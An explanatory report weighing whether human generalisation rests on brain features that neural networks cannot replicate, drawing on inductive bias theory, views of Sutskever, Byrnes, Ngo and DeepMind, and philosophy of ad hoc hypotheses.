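# Does human generalisation depend on features of the brain that neural networks cannot replicate?

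## What is being compared, and what "cannot replicate" could mean

Generalisation is the ability to perform well on cases outside a learner's experience. People can generalise from fairly few examples, while artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, usually need far more data. Researchers disagree about whether this difference comes from something in the brain that networks cannot have. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave an early statement of this worry, and a reply to it, in 2020. Ngo expected machines to reach human level on broad tasks, such as running a company, by reusing skills learned on quite different tasks, much as people do. One possible obstacle was that general intelligence had needed specific features of human brains, or of our ancestors' environment, to arise. Ngo replied that most such features could be recreated in artificial training environments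 or in the networks themselves. Quantum properties of neurons would be very hard to simulate precisely, but Ngo thought the brain too messy for intelligence to depend on effects at that scale.

The reply is short and depends on the word "most". It also leaves open what a network would have to match, and what would count as being unable to match it. Both points remain open in later disputes, including the one over OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's claim that models generalise much worse than people.

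### How a network learns, and why a good fit is not enough

A neural network consists of many simple units and the adjustable numbers, or parameters, that set how strongly one unit affects another. The parameters start at random values, so the first outputs are useless. Training then repeats one step a great many times: measure the error on some examples, and change every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. This is gradient descent. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes the step as

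$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \nabla L(\theta_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, $L$ for the error on the training examples, $\nabla L$ for the slope of that error with respect to each parameter, and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

The formula does not include new cases. Suppose a thermometer reads 20 degrees at noon, at one o'clock and at two o'clock. A flat line at 20 fits the readings perfectly. So does every curve of the form $20 + c \cdot t(t-1)(t-2)$, where $t$ is the number of hours since noon and $c$ is any number, because the added term is zero at each of the three readings. For three o'clock, the flat line gives 20 degrees, the curve with $c = 1$ gives 26, and the curve with $c = -5$ gives minus 10. The three readings don't determine which is right. The same problem arises in networks on a much larger scale. They often have far more parameters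 than training examples, Vardi notes, and most of the settings that fit the training data would do badly on anything else. Gradient descent nonetheless tends to arrive at settings that do well on new cases.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one pattern over others that fit its data equally well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates it with curves like these. The learner may use very high powers of $t$, but each coefficient $w_j$ adds a penalty of $\gamma^j w_j^2$, with $\gamma$ greater than 1, so higher powers are penalised more. With $\gamma = 2$, the thermometer curve with $c = 1$, which multiplies out to $20 + 2t - 3t^2 + t^3$, has a penalty 52 higher than the flat line's and fits no better. The learner therefore prefers the flat line, although it can still represent the other curves. In Wilson's experiments, a flexible curve with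 such a penalty did at least as well as both a rigid simple curve and a flexible one without the penalty, on small and large data sets alike. The penalised curve can also fit pure noise exactly, so a learner's capacity to memorise anything is weak evidence that it cannot generalise.

A bias helps only when it matches how the world works. The flat line is a poor guess for midnight, and someone who has experienced a few hundred days would make a better one from the same three readings. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) broadly attributes human learning from few examples to strong expectations about physics and behaviour, which people have gained from evolution, experience or both before they meet the task.

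Wilson also presents a bound that ties bias to the amount of data. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{error on training cases} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Here $h$ is the pattern the learner settles on, $n$ is the number of training examples, $\Delta$ is the range the error can take, and $P(h)$ is the weight $h$ had before any data came in. If the learner's bias already favours the right pattern, $P(h)$ is large and a small $n$ gives a good guarantee; otherwise $n$ has to be larger. So a learner may need little data because of its initial bias, whatever it is made of. The bound applies only if the new cases come from the same source as the training cases. Ilievski and colleagues point out that no general guarantee exists for out-of-distribution cases, meaning test cases that differ in kind from the training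 cases.

### Three ways to generalise better

"People generalise better" might mean that they need less data, that they handle out-of-distribution cases better, or that they make fewer mistakes when a task changes slightly. One learner can outperform another in some of these ways but not others.

A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data to reach a given level of performance. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, measured sample efficiency separately from performance on out-of-distribution text. They compared language models with equal scores on familiar data to see which had needed fewer examples and which did better on unfamiliar data. Larger models needed fewer examples in all three tasks tested, but on average they did better on unfamiliar data in only one, judging whether a review was favourable. Even that task had an exception,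 in which larger models trained on single sentences did worse on whole paragraphs than smaller models with the same score on sentences. The models were small by today's standards, and their scores are little guide to those of current models, but the results show that sample efficiency can improve without better performance on unfamiliar data. *VIGOR* (2026) reports the reverse in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. Its method made an existing learner robust to visual distractions it had never encountered, but the learner needed about as much training as before.

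Reliability across small variations is another separate property. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and put each question repeatedly to 18 models. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent. A learner that gets one answer in a hundred wrong, independently each time, has only about an 85 per cent chance of giving sixteen correct answers in a row.

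We don't know whether people would give steadier answers. Single human answers to the original question in each group were right 90.8 per cent of the time, but Kelly and colleagues did not give people the variants or ask them to repeat their answers. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a survey-based comparison, found that people agreed with themselves across rewordings of a question about 85 per cent of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but we can't assume that people are more consistent than models. A model might need vastly more data than a person to learn something and still give steadier answers once it has learned it.

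### Three claims inside "cannot"

The phrase "networks cannot replicate it" is just as loose. At its strongest, it means that no computer, running any program, could do what the brain does. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose holds a view of this type about thought in general. As *Is thinking computable?* summarises it, the laws of quantum physics may govern mental processes, and these laws may not be computable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure could work out their results. For this to limit networks, human generalisation would also have to depend on the non-computable part.

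A weaker claim, about method, is that networks of the present kind, trained by gradient descent, do not acquire the ability, though some other program could. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) is about objections to machine consciousness, a separate question, but it also discusses critics such as Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and Josh Tenenbaum, who argue that current algorithms lack something crucial for general intelligence or understanding. It distinguishes two ways to read such criticism. One is that every computational approach will run into similar limits. The other is that a different program would work, for instance a hybrid of networks and explicit symbolic rules. On the second reading, the criticism is close to a research proposal and does not support the idea that machines must stay below people. The claim about method is also somewhat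 vague, since researchers can add a good deal to a network before everyone agrees that it has become something else.

"Cannot replicate" could also mean that networks could do it in principle, but only with an infeasible amount of resources. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer what they regard as a proof of something like this for all machine learning. They grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. They then imagine an engineer who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. The engineer needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program that picks human-like behaviour somewhat more often than chance would. If some method could do this in a feasible amount of time, they argue, it could also solve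 a problem that an earlier proof had shown to be intractable, which is to distinguish a data source that a small, efficient program predicts perfectly from one that no small program predicts noticeably better than chance. They conclude that no feasible method exists, and that the resources needed grow astronomically as situations become more complex.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. The proof requires a method that works on practically any data source a computer can sample efficiently, but an engineer only needs one that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. By the same reasoning, learning to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, would be intractable too, yet networks learned to do that years ago. This looks decisive against the proof as it stands,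 though it does not show that human-like behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it is. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and deal with inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a method to favour some patterns over others. For example, no method can learn every possible temperature curve from a few readings, but a forecasting method only has to learn the kinds that occur.

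Even a repaired version of the proof would not support the in-principle claim, because it assumes that the program exists and argues only that finding it from data would take too long. The same goes for less formal evidence of resource demands, such as the amount of text that a language model needs or the computing power that a detailed simulation of neurons would take. A better method could reduce these requirements and cheaper hardware could make them easier to meet, but neither can make a non-computable process computable. Large enough requirements may matter as much as an impossibility for a forecast of the next ten years, but not for the question of a permanent limit. In Ngo's remark about quantum properties, "very hard to simulate precisely" describes a practical difficulty, but the reply that intelligence probably does not depend on such effects would, if correct, also answer the in-principle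 claim.

### The two views

On the special-feature view, human generalisation depends on something in the brain that neural networks lack and cannot be given. Its supporters point to how little data people need and how well they often handle unfamiliar cases. They conclude that networks cannot generalise beyond a certain level, however large they are or however much data they are trained on. This conclusion requires either the in-principle claim, or the method claim plus a reason why nobody could change the method enough. Someone who holds only that today's training falls short is making a much weaker claim.

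Supporters of the no-ceiling view point out that networks already succeed on cases they were not trained on, and see no principled reason for progress to stop just short of human performance. They argue that assuming a ceiling is ad hoc (done only to save a claim) unless someone names the missing feature and shows that networks cannot have it. They can still accept that the present gap is large and may be very expensive to close.

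## The case that human generalisation rests on special features of the brain

Some of the researchers who argue most strongly that brains differ from today's networks also expect machines to overcome the difference. Their arguments support the idea that the brain has something today's networks lack, but give much less support to the idea that networks can never have it.

### Sutskever: people may simply be better learners

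Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, a network that helped start the current wave of AI, and founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 25 November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. One of his examples was a coding model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

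Sutskever thinks models may generalise poorly partly because of how companies train them. Companies add practice tasks that resemble the public tests, so the models do better on the tests than at real work. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. When Patel asked what the second student had that the first lacked, Sutskever could only say that some people have "it". The comparison slightly weakens the special-feature view, because both students have human brains. If narrow practice can make a person generalise poorly, narrow training may explain some of the gap between people and models.

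Sutskever's main argument concerns whether evolution explains how little data people need. He thinks it could for vision and movement. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they start with excellent eyesight, and Sutskever believes that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, after seeing rather little of the world. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them quickly and reliably. He infers that people's advantage does not come from a complicated prior (a built-in set of expectations), and that they "might just have better machine learning, period".

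This rules out an inherited talent specific to programming, but people could still inherit expectations about objects, causes and plans that also help with programming. In the bound that Wilson presents, such a broad bias would give the right pattern a large $P(h)$ in many tasks at once, and from the outside it would look much like a better way of learning. People also designed mathematical notation and programming languages for human readers, which helps explain why these suit human biases. Patel also pointed out that models already outperform the average person at mathematics and coding. The argument therefore has to be about how fast and how robustly people learn such skills, rather than how good they become.

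Even if Sutskever is right, his inference makes the human advantage look easier to copy than the evolutionary explanation does. A programmer might write down a general principle of learning, but a huge stock of inherited knowledge would be harder to reconstruct.

Sutskever also suggested that emotions contribute to human generalisation. He had read about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man spoke fluently and did fine on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever connected this to the value function, which in reinforcement learning is a running estimate of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and can learn from it before the game ends. A model trained without such an estimate may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and learns nothing until then. Sutskever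 said emotions may shape the human value function in ways that evolution has hardwired. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that sets the learning part's goals and rewards.

Sutskever himself told Patel, however, that anything a learner can do with a value function it can also do without one, just more slowly. The lack of a value function might therefore explain why networks need so much training, but it would not limit what they could eventually learn to do. The patient's case also gives this explanation little support, because he kept the abilities that puzzles and tests measure and lost the ability to make decisions, which is not obviously the same as losing the ability to cope with unfamiliar cases.

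Sutskever said of machines learning as people do, "I think it can be done," and cited the existence of people as proof. He has opinions about the principle involved but said that circumstances made it hard to discuss in detail, so outsiders cannot check whether it explains the gap. Investors have still backed his company, which had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

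### Byrnes: an undiscovered algorithm in the cortex

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies the safety of future AI at the Astera Institute, is more specific about where the difference lies. Byrnes's argument in *Foom & Doom 1: Brain in a box in a basement* (2025) goes roughly as follows.

- Human beings invented farming, science and computers without anyone to teach them. Some algorithm can therefore do such things, because brains do them.
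- The algorithm is mainly a way of learning, and it sits mainly in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex starts out more or less random and uniform, with about a hundred million repeating units of roughly six layers each.
- It must be fairly simple. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the genome, which is small, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees.
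- Nobody has discovered it yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, and the theories disagree. A complete and correct one would let someone build a simulation that could see, talk and found companies, but the existing simulations are toys.
- Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, which learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text, do not run this algorithm and will not come to run it by growing.
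- Someone will eventually find it, and machines will then run it. In June 2025 Byrnes guessed that this would take "probably 5 to 25 years".

The small size of the genome limits how complicated the brain's starting design can be, but networks have compact starting designs too. According to a reply published under *Foom & Doom 1*, a thirty-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, although it took years of research to get there. So a small genome is no evidence that the cortex works differently from a network, though it is some evidence that people could one day write down the difference if there is one.

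The existence of the cortex also doesn't show what language models cannot do. That takes a separate argument, which Byrnes says in *Foom & Doom 1* he will not give there. His illustration is that deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, whereas a language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce grammar by itself. This fairly contrasts children with text prediction, but it's less clear that it contrasts brains with neural networks, because the children had other people to communicate with, while the imagined model has nobody to talk to and nothing to talk about.

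Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* comes closer to an argument. Byrnes imagines a network that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, changing its parameters over a million steps. A second network is trained to predict the first one's next move throughout this process. Its parameters are then fixed, as a language model's normally are while people use it. Byrnes thinks the second network could not take over and improve as the first did, because it would have to reproduce the effect of all the first network's parameter changes while its own parameters stayed the same. He grants that a fixed network can imitate a few steps of learning, but doubts that it can imitate millions.

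Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model may be good at imitating Joe both today and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, because its training text includes writing by people at both stages. It can't imitate the process by which Joe changes, at least not well enough to go on and build a field that nobody has written about. Byrnes's favourite test is to imagine sealing a group of geniuses in a virtual world for a hundred years. Human geniuses would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy, but he thinks language models with fixed parameters would not, however much text they could process at once.

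I find the argument about fixed parameters fairly convincing as far as it goes.

Byrnes's argument covers only models whose parameters stay fixed, and developers can change parameters whenever they pay for more training. He warns readers not to take the essay as proof that language models cannot reach superintelligence. His examples of real, open-ended learning are the human brain, the Atari-playing deep Q network of 2013, and AlphaZero, the 2017 program that taught itself chess and Go. The last two are neural networks. If they learn in the open-ended way that the brain does, Byrnes is distinguishing between two ways of training networks, not between networks and brains as the special-feature view requires.

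Language models also learn by trial and reward, on problems whose answers a program can check. Byrnes's *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) accepts that this training matters but holds that most of what the models can do still comes from imitating human text. A discussion under the post shows how much depends on what counts as new. Suppose a problem takes twenty correct steps in a row, and a model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is $0.1^{20}$, which is effectively zero. If training raises the figure to 95 per cent per step, the chance becomes $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent. Byrnes would not call this a new way of solving the problem, since the model could already take every step. That seems a reasonable description of where the ability came from. But if generalisation means performance on new cases, a model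 that goes from almost never solving such problems to solving about a third of them has improved greatly.

### How the claim has changed

Byrnes has revised the claim since 2025. In early 2026, he told Liron in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* that he should never have said language models would "plateau", because even chess engines keep getting better at chess. He now says that language models will never match the brain in some respects. He also admitted that, if forced to guess, he would probably have underestimated what they can do by now. He grants that they generalise well enough to solve practically any new Olympiad-style mathematics problem. On his revised view, they lack the ability to invent concepts, absorb them, and keep building further concepts on them for years.

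Byrnes made the most recent version of this claim in a July 2026 comment under *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. He says that people can do a kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, that language models can't, "not now and not ever". He calls this an opinion that he is not defending, and says he finds it tricky to turn into predictions about what future models will fail to do.

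In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to illustrate how a problem could resist great effort and still have an elegant solution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have since proved it. Byrnes had already answered earlier results of this sort by arguing that mathematicians could understand them with concepts they already had, whereas humans built the vast structure of number theory from nothing over centuries. The proof therefore does not refute him outright. It would count against him more if it builds new theory in layers than if it combines known ideas. Still, any limit that allows for this proof is far from a general ceiling just below human performance.

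Some of his examples would make better tests. For instance, he guesses that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he would use it better than a coding model could. Someone could run that experiment, since it doesn't require a century in a sealed box.

### Why copying might be impossible

The brain proves only that a physical object can generalise as people do, though Sutskever and Byrnes both treat it as proof that a machine could do the same. A computer can do so too if it can carry out whatever the brain's success depends on. On the strong form of the special-feature view, it cannot, because that success depends on living tissue, a body, or a physical process that no program can reproduce.

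Living tissue is a more plausible requirement for consciousness than for generalisation. Perhaps a simulated brain would feel nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. But generalisation is the ability to handle unfamiliar cases, so a program that handled every such case as well as a person would generalise equally well, whatever it ran on and whether or not it felt anything. Someone who thinks metabolism is essential to generalisation must therefore claim that no program could calculate metabolism's effects on behaviour, or that the calculation would take too much computing power.

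The argument that generalisation depends on having a body is more plausible as an account of how people learn. They spend years moving about, handling things and keeping themselves out of danger, and a model trained only on text lacks that experience. Sutskever told Patel that robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of simulated practice, but that teaching one a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person learns it seemed very out of reach. This is evidence of a large gap but not of a permanent one, because engineers can put a network in a robot and let it learn there. A defender could reply that the body has to be alive, but that returns to the argument about living tissue.

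If generalisation depended on a non-computable process of the kind Penrose proposes, the brain's ability to generalise would not prove that computers can do the same. But neural networks already generalise to some extent without such a process.

It may also be feasible to copy the brain's way of learning, but only with a great deal of computing power. Sutskever raised this possibility, saying that individual neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, in which case "things might be more difficult". Byrnes leans strongly the other way. He guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch once someone knows the algorithm. Both think the brain has a better way of learning, but they evidently disagree by a huge factor about how much computing power copying it would take.

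### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument for a ceiling has five premises. Sutskever and Byrnes accept most of them, with qualifications.

| Premise | Sutskever | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People generalise better than networks. | Accepts | Accepts for language models, mainly in building new knowledge over long periods |
| 2. The gap persists as networks grow. | Largely accepts: a hundred times the scale would help but not transform everything | Accepts for language models |
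| 3. The brain has a feature that networks lack. | Accepts, but will not describe it | Accepts for language models: the learning algorithm of the cortex |
| 4. This feature explains the gap. | Accepts | Accepts |
| 5. Nobody can give networks this feature. | Rejects for machines | Rejects for machines; doubts that language models could have it |

Patel also rejects the idea that machines cannot have it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he says current models lack abilities they would need to be broadly useful in the economy, but he still expects human-like machine intelligence "in the next decade or two". Penrose would accept the fifth premise about thought in general, but his view about the physics of thought does not by itself show that the gap in generalisation persists or what causes it.

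One can consistently accept the second premise and reject the fifth, because changing how a network learns may work even if making it larger does not. But anyone who accepts only the first four premises has no argument for a limit on how well neural networks can generalise.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because its supporters name different features. Byrnes locates the special feature in the cortex. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, as working rather like an artificial network. It identifies the missing part as the hippocampus, which lets people take in new information without overwriting the old. Both accounts could be partly right, but evidence that the cortex resembles an artificial network would support the article's account and undermine Byrnes's.

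The fourth premise is hard to test for anyone who also believes the fifth. The obvious test is to build the proposed feature into a network and see whether the gap closes. If it does, the feature explains the gap, but the fifth premise is false because a network now has the feature. A defender of all five premises needs other evidence, such as people who have lost the feature and generalise worse as a result. The man without emotions is roughly such a case, but he still did fine on the tests.

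## The case that a ceiling below humans would be ad hoc

An argument for a ceiling below humans must assume that nobody can give networks whatever the brain has. People who reject the ceiling see no independent support for this assumption. Their published statements do not seem to use the words "ad hoc", so the full argument has to be pieced together from separate points by Ngo, Google DeepMind and the blogger Scott Alexander.

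### The argument and where its parts come from

In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo told Daniel Filan that networks and brains differ in many ways but also have a lot in common. Ngo thought that, over decades, developers could train networks with as much computing power as one human brain uses, or even as much as all the brains in human history. At that point, one would need "some specific reason" to think that networks would be much worse or much less efficient than brains. Without one, Ngo would give significant credence to networks having the same general abilities as people, but was very unsure how many new algorithms that would take.

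Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety research. One of them is "no human ceiling", which means that AI abilities will not stop improving once they match those of the most capable people. They give three grounds for it:

- Machines already beat the best people at several tasks. In 2024 the top chess program had a rating of 3643, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. By the standard formula, the program's expected score against Carlsen at that peak is $1/(1+10^{-(3643-2882)/400})$, or about 0.988 points per game.
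- AI is moving from systems that do one thing to systems that do many, so they expect machines to overtake people at more and more tasks.
- They looked for a principled argument that progress would stop at the human level and found none. They call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal" and accept that such an argument may exist.

The chess ratings are good evidence that human skill is not a natural limit on how well a machine can do a given task. They are much weaker evidence about generalisation, since a program can beat everyone at chess and be unable to play anything else. The assumption also concerns what happens after machines match people, so it doesn't address whether a network could stall below the human level. Shah and colleagues address that question with a separate assumption, that the current approach to AI will keep working. They see no obviously insurmountable barrier in the years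 to 2030, and would find it surprising if more computing power and data stopped producing meaningful gains.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Alexander argues that even if today's networks are a dead end and human-level AI needs a "new paradigm", as some people say, the delay need not be long. Sceptics usually think the field went wrong with the transformer, the network design behind large language models, introduced in 2017. Alexander's rule of thumb is to expect the next advance of that size to take about as long as the time since the last one. A common way to make the rule precise is to put the chance of another advance within $t$ years at $t/(a+t)$, where $a$ is the number of years since the last one. With $a = 9$, that gives a 50 per cent chance within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which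 Alexander dates to 2010, the corresponding figures are sixteen years and a little over five.

The rule relies on a single past interval and assumes that another advance is coming. It therefore counters the view that the present method is wrong, but not the view that no program could do what the brain does. Alexander also says that human-level AI will very likely use neural networks because the brain is one. This stretches the term to cover both brains and artificial networks, the two things the dispute compares.

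Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Networks already do well on cases outside their training, and they improve as developers add computing power, data and better methods.
2. Developers can keep adding these.
3. Human ability is not a general limit on machines, which have passed it at several tasks.
4. Nobody has named a feature that human generalisation depends on and that networks cannot have.
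5. Without such a feature, there is no reason for the improvement to stop just below people rather than somewhere else.
6. So a ceiling just below people is an unsupported assumption, and nobody should rule out networks that generalise as well as people do.

The fifth premise is that it would be an odd coincidence if the limits of gradient descent fell just short of the human level. Evolution set that level under constraints such as skull size and the energy a body can spare, which don't apply to gradient descent. Naming a brain feature that networks cannot replicate would remove the coincidence, because the ceiling would then be the furthest a learner can get without the feature that takes people further.

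The fourth premise is that a search has failed, and how much that counts against a ceiling depends on how likely the search was to succeed. If someone starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance of a ceiling, and a search would find the reason for a real ceiling half the time, then finding nothing lowers the chance to $0.15/0.85$, or about 18 per cent. If the search would find the reason only one time in ten, the chance falls only to $0.27/0.97$, or about 28 per cent. For features of the brain, one in ten seems closer, because the cortex is still so poorly understood, so the failure to name a feature is probably only weak evidence against a ceiling.

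### What makes a hypothesis ad hoc

Saying that someone adopted a hypothesis only to save a claim describes their motive. Schindler points out in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* that this does not explain what is wrong with the hypothesis.

Karl Popper called a hypothesis ad hoc if it could be tested only against the evidence that prompted it. In 1887 Michelson and Morley tried and failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. Lorentz and FitzGerald defended the ether theory by proposing that objects moving through the ether shrink by just enough to hide the effect. This was Popper's main example, but the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that the proposal had another testable consequence, which a later experiment refuted, and Popper conceded the point. Einstein had also called the proposal ad hoc, so he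 cannot have been objecting to a lack of independent tests.

Imre Lakatos distinguished three senses of "ad hoc". A hypothesis may make no new predictions, it may make new predictions that nobody has confirmed, or it may have no place in the research programme's own plan for developing its theory. Jarrett Leplin also required, among other things, that the hypothesis lack independent support and that the awkward evidence be connected with other problems facing the theory. The condition about connected problems fits a bare ceiling rather well, since why networks should stop improving is tied to why they generalise at all, and the ceiling explains neither. Votsis, in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within*, thinks Leplin was wrong to assume that scientists share a single concept of the ad hoc.

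Schindler's own view is that a hypothesis is ad hoc if it is arbitrary, meaning that neither the theory it saves nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it, or to prefer the particular value it gives to some quantity. For example, Mercury and Venus never appear far from the Sun. Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, could fit this only by assuming that the centres of certain circles always stay on the line from the Earth to the Sun. Copernicus didn't need this assumption, because planets that orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does cannot appear far from the Sun.

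Schindler's remark about particular values applies to a ceiling because a ceiling has a height. If someone says that networks will stop somewhere below people, and raises that ceiling whenever networks improve, then its height is a number they adjust to fit the evidence. In Schindler's survey of 492 scientists and 86 philosophers, reported in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, more than half of each group agreed that having many such adjustable numbers is a mark of an ad hoc hypothesis. Even more, about 60 per cent of the scientists and 67.5 per cent of the philosophers, chose a lack of independent support. Only about 40 per cent chose Schindler's own criterion, a poor fit with what we know.

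Some philosophers would drop the term "ad hoc". Hunt, in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses*, concludes that judgements about which hypotheses are ad hoc rest on individual scientists' taste, and notes that later data can apparently reverse them. Schindler answers that scientists who disagree may be mistaken, and that if ad hoc hypotheses were as good as any others, people could keep patching any theory for ever. Schindler seems right, but the survey also suggests that calling a hypothesis ad hoc is a milder criticism than it sounds. Only about a quarter of the scientists would never use an ad hoc hypothesis, and many of the rest would accept one for a while, or when nobody has a better idea.

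### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of where Le Verrier had calculated. Mercury's closest point to the Sun also moves slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, and in 1859 Le Verrier suggested that a planet or a group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit was responsible. Astronomers looked for this planet, Vulcan, for decades. Several reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion with a new theory of gravity and no extra planet.

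Schindler, following Leplin, says there is no evidence that astronomers thought Neptune was an ad hoc hypothesis before it was seen, although philosophers often describe it that way. Given how Uranus was moving, Newton's theory was itself a good reason to expect another planet. The same goes for Vulcan, so by Schindler's standard neither hypothesis was ad hoc, even though Vulcan turned out not to exist. Other hypotheses were ad hoc but turned out to be right. Max Planck proposed that energy comes in fixed amounts because this fitted measurements of heat radiation, and physicists then worked for decades to find a theoretical reason for it. So a ceiling just below people could be real even if it is ad hoc, meaning that nobody has good grounds for believing in it yet.

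People infer a special feature of the brain from a difference they can observe, much as astronomers have inferred unseen planets. Le Verrier could say where to look for the planet Vulcan, so the failed searches counted against it. Someone who says only that the brain must have some special feature gives others nowhere to look. Byrnes does better, since he at least points to the cortex.

### Four conditions for the special-feature view

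These accounts suggest four conditions under which the special-feature view would not be ad hoc. The list is this report's own, since none of these philosophers was writing about neural networks.

1. The feature is known to exist from evidence other than the gap between people and networks.
2. It improves generalisation.
3. Networks lack it.
4. Nobody can add it to them.

The first condition is that there must be evidence for the feature besides the fact that people generalise better than neural networks. Without such evidence, citing the feature explains nothing, just as citing a "sleep-inducing power" does not explain why opium makes people sleepy.

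The second comes from Schindler's demand for a reason. Brains have many features that networks lack, including a blood supply, and most of them presumably don't directly affect how people handle unfamiliar cases. A defender of the ceiling has to show how the feature helps, or at least that people generalise worse without it. If the defender can also say how much it helps, they can no longer adjust the height of the ceiling at will.

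The other two conditions connect the feature to a ceiling. A network has no hippocampus, but some other part of it may do the same job, so a defender has to show that networks lack the feature's function. If engineers can add the feature, its absence today gives no reason to expect networks to stay behind. A defender also has to say which kind of "cannot" the fourth condition involves, because only impossibility in principle would rule out every future machine that runs a program.

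The first condition is too strict for a scientist who proposes a feature in order to look for it. That scientist needs only a reason to expect the feature and somewhere to search. Neptune was a respectable hypothesis in 1845, when nobody had independent evidence for it. But people who conclude that networks will always stay below humans are treating the feature as an established fact, so they need independent evidence. Le Verrier had good reasons to look for Vulcan, but those reasons didn't establish that it existed.

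### Arguments that would also rule out people

In 2023 Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, collected ten arguments against the idea that language models will reach human-level general intelligence mainly by getting bigger. Skalse wanted to make the sceptical case easier to find and did not think any of the arguments was a strong refutation. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that four of the ten would equally show that people are not generally intelligent.

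The first of the four comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a red block on a blue one, which suggests that thoughts are made of parts that combine like words in a sentence. Networks supposedly do not represent things this way. Shah asked how anyone knew this about networks, and what was true of brains but not of networks. The strengths of signals between brain cells look no more like words than the numbers in a network.

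Another argument is that intelligence requires programs that operate on variables, whereas most networks are more like fixed circuits. Shah answered that brains also have a finite number of cells with particular connections, and that networks can carry out programs by writing down their reasoning step by step. Skalse thought finite size was irrelevant, since an ordinary computer is also finite and we still understand it best as a machine that can run any program. The important factor is how the parts end up connected, and nobody knows what determines that in the brain.

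Skalse also cited GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that could play decent chess but struggled with mazes of about five positions when they were described in words. This suggested that it had memorised chess games rather than learned to search for solutions. Shah bet that Skalse could play chess but could not work out how a protein folds, even with a description of the rules. Skalse expected to manage it if the problem were about as large as chess, which Shah found hard to believe.

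The last of the four was that networks tend to lose old knowledge when they train on new material. Shah pointed out that people forget things all the time. Skalse suggested that people are more strategic about what they forget, but said this was only an impression.

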